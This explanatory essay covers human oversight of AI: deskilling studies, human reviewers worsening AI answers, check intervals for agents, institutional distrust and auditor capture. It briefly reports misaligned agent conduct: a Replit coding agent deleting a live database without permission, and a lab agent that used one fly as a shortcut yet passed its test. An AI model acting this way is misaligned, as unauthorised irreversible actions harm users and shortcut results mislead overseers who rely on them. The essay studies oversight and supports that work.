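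Researchers have measured skill loss in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using it in other procedures. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told reporters that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI (Fortune, 2025). But something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats such evidence as a reason for further research and not as proof.

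A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
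| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from Poland, where the doctors were still using AI in other procedures. If so, the loss may fade once people stop using the system, which would not help an overseer who works with one every day.

The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, and two of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six endoscopists.

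The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. This is sensible but may not be enough, because the Polish doctors got worse at unassisted colonoscopies even though they were still performing them. An institution should therefore also test its overseers' unaided performance. It would need about 800 cases before and 800 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 22%, so one person's ordinary caseload will rarely reveal it. Spotting a polyp is a visual task, and the studies don't show how quickly people lose the ability to judge a contract or a scientific source.

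### When a human check makes the result worse

Skilled reviewers can also do harm. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Li and colleagues cite, people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, but they did better than people alone.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. An AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer working alone would get 80. When the reviewer checks the system's answers, they correct four of its ten mistakes but change six right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 88 right.

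The only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found had a similar result. Doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is an old model, and the trial used written cases instead of patients, but the doctors still gained almost nothing from using a model that scored much higher than they did.

The meta-analysis reports an average, so it doesn't show that every human check is harmful. Suppose the hypothetical reviewer had a reliable reference that the system lacked, and used it to correct nine of the ten mistakes while spoiling only one right answer. The score would rise to 98. An institution can find out whether its reviewers help or harm by counting the errors they correct and the right answers they spoil. Training reviewers to be wary of AI doesn't replace this count, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice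 misled even doctors who had received such training.

### The right number from one fly

Sometimes only a person who knows the field can tell that something is wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's rule was to take an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group.

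That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the number. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. The answer key was correct, but it was the wrong reference for judging the method, so the laboratory relied on its members' knowledge of how to do such an analysis.

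In a second task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should move in alternation. This quick check catches some errors, but it would miss an indexing error that the laboratory knew about. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame, even though the code runs and the plot looks normal.

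Reviewing everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. An overseer needs time to read such a record, the expertise to recognise a bad method, and the authority to reject the result. An overseer without these may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had no real power to prevent.

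### How far apart checks can be

Reviewers' time is scarce, so an institution has to decide when to use it. Li and colleagues derive the longest stretch of work that an agent should do between checks:

1. Let *p* be the lowest probability that the agent gets a step right, given that it got the earlier ones right.
2. The probability that it gets *L* steps in a row right is then at least *p* to the power *L*.
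3. Let τ be the target, the lowest acceptable probability that the whole stretch is right before anyone checks it.
4. The longest stretch that meets the target is *L*\* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down.

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is 50%, the answer is 13 steps. The probability that all are right is 51% for 13 steps and 49% for 14. The permitted stretch depends heavily on both numbers:

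| Reliability per step | Longest stretch, 50% target | Longest stretch, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 105 steps |

With the 50% target, a 100-step task needs eight checks, including one at the end, if each step is 95% reliable, but only two if each step is 99% reliable. Making the agent more reliable can therefore save reviewers more time than making them work faster.

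The formula assumes that each stretch starts from a correct state and that *p* doesn't fall as the work goes on. The steps need not be independent. The formula also doesn't account for how much harm an error does. According to Li and colleagues, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database without permission. A check every 13 steps wouldn't prevent a deletion at step four, so they recommend an extra check before any serious, irreversible action.

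A 50% target also means that nearly half of the stretches may contain an error when the reviewer receives them, so the checks must be reliable. Suppose a check never spoils correct work and fixes faulty work 99% of the time. Over the eight checks, the chance that at least one leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If the checks fix faulty work only 80% of the time, perhaps because the reviewers' handbook has degraded, that limit rises to 56%.

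By the same calculation, a single check at the end of the task would fail at most 1% of the time if it fixed 99% of faulty work. Although 1% is lower than 3.8%, Li and colleagues warn that these limits can't rank the two plans. The 3.8% includes failures that a later check repairs. The 1% assumes that a reviewer can untangle 100 steps as reliably as 13, which is doubtful when a simple question about presidents produced 7,230 words. Someone also has to measure the reliability of both the agent and the checks, which itself requires a trusted reference.

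### Building distrust into the institution

Reviewers and auditors can be incompetent or have reasons to look away. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, borrows a remedy from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust democracies because elections, courts and the separation of powers all assume that officials may behave badly. Laux turns this idea into six principles for the people who oversee AI. Applied to the keepers of a drug handbook, they would work roughly as follows:

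- *Justification:* the keepers publish evidence that they do the job well, such as the results of tests with known errors.
- *Periodic mandates:* outside auditors rotate, so that none of them depends on pleasing the same client.
- *Collective decisions:* several people approve a change, since one person may be biased or corrupt.
- *Limited powers:* another institution with similar technical skill can challenge the keepers.
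- *Accountability:* patients harmed by a wrong entry can appeal or sue.
- *Transparency:* the keepers disclose how they work, including any use of AI.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates every two years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how the handbook works, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, and Laux thinks two is almost always too few to gain much from pooling judgments, though the requirement may deter corruption.

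Laux wrote about drafts of the Act and mainly had public institutions in mind. Laux derived the principles from political theory and didn't test them on AI oversight, so an institution that adopts them should check whether they reduce errors.

### One authority or several

Someone also has to choose the reference. A government could name one official handbook, or several organisations could maintain rival ones.

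| | One central authority | Several rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A mistake reaches everyone | Disagreements expose mistakes, if the rivals work separately |
| Capture | An interested company has one target | It needs a majority if the rivals vote, but only the weakest if it can choose among them |
| Cost | Society pays for the work once | It pays several times and must also settle disputes |
| Public acceptance | Everyone gets the same answer, including people who reject the authority | People can use a source they trust, but may end up with different facts |

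If three handbooks each give the wrong answer to 5% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But the three disagree on 14% of the questions, and somebody may have to investigate those. If all three copy from one database, they never disagree, and the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single handbook.

Competition can also make capture easier. AI developers who choose their own auditors can pick the most lenient, much as an intruder who wants to impersonate a website can pick the weakest certificate authority. Laux notes that an auditor who wants repeat business may go easy on a client, but also thinks competition among oversight providers could work well. Whether it does probably depends on who chooses the auditors. They gain by being lenient if the developer chooses them, but by being thorough if a regulator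 assigns them and publishes how many planted errors each one finds.

For a list of retracted papers, one central register with a public log of changes seems best, because the entries are simple and outsiders can check them. Rival panels make more sense where experts reasonably disagree, such as on whether a treatment's benefits justify its risks. These recommendations come from the argument above, not from a trial of the two arrangements.

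### Institutions or digital tools

In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) favours institutional remedies for deepfakes over digital ones. Nikon's trouble with signed photographs supports this preference, since people had to find and deal with the false signatures. Institutions still need digital tools, because Nikon could revoke certificates only if it had issued them in the first place.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes building both. On the technical side, each AI agent would carry a signed credential that could identify its owner, its model version and the main data used to train it. Agents would log their exchanges in a standard format. If two agents gave conflicting information, a third could examine the logs and decide between them. The logs would give human overseers a useful record, but the third agent may share the others'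 mistakes, so its verdict would also need to be checked against a reference. Marchal and colleagues also acknowledge that tracking who wrote what could help governments or companies spy on people.

One social proposal is to create "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted. Groups of libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them, some local and some global. If one person can vet 20 items a day, a million items would take about 230 years of full-time work, so a sanctuary's maintainers will have to keep it small or check most items lightly. Like any archive, it also needs a way to correct old mistakes.

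Marchal and colleagues work at Google, which develops AI agents, but they don't want developers to set the rules alone. They write that central moderation might keep shared sources clean, but that cultures differ over what counts as good evidence. They therefore suggest that a system's rules should at least be transparent, open to revision and free from any single owner's control. These requirements are easier to agree on than a list of facts, though people will still disagree about who gets to take part.

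### Authority to set a standard and accuracy in applying it

Li and colleagues conclude that human judgment is "an ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a system has to meet a standard that says what counts as success.
2. Setting or revising that standard takes authority, which people or institutions receive under rules that a society has adopted.
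3. Being good at a task doesn't give anyone, human or machine, that authority.
4. People can let software apply the standard, but its authority still comes from them.

The third step is persuasive. Even if an AI system could predict better than any doctor how a treatment would affect a patient's lifespan and pain, it wouldn't be entitled to decide that the patient should accept more pain to live longer. The law can make a similar distinction. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

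However, much of the conclusion is built into the definitions. Li and colleagues consider only systems that serve human purposes, and define whoever sets the goal as an authorised person or institution. The argument doesn't show that people will use their authority well, or often. A hospital board could vote once to let an AI system revise its dosing policy indefinitely. The system's authority would still come from people, but they would no longer be exercising much judgment.

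The argument also doesn't imply that accuracy requires people. According to Laux, Airbus developed systems that can override a pilot's input to prevent human error, while Boeing let pilots override the automation. People chose both designs, so both respect human authority, even though Airbus's can overrule the pilot. Accident records are needed to judge which design is safer.

Authority can't change facts either. A library board can decide that its catalogue should include preprints, but it can't make an invented paper exist. If the board's claim about whether a paper exists conflicts with the result of a careful search, the overseer should trust the search result.

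Some decisions need both authority and accuracy. A bank that blocks suspicious card payments must choose how likely fraud has to be before its software blocks one. Suppose blocking at 50% stops 80 frauds and 40 honest payments a day, while blocking at 90% stops 50 frauds and two honest payments. Software can estimate those numbers, perhaps better than any employee. Someone with authority over the bank's policy has to decide whether stopping 30 more frauds is worth blocking 38 more honest payments, and they need enough skill to notice if the estimates are wrong.
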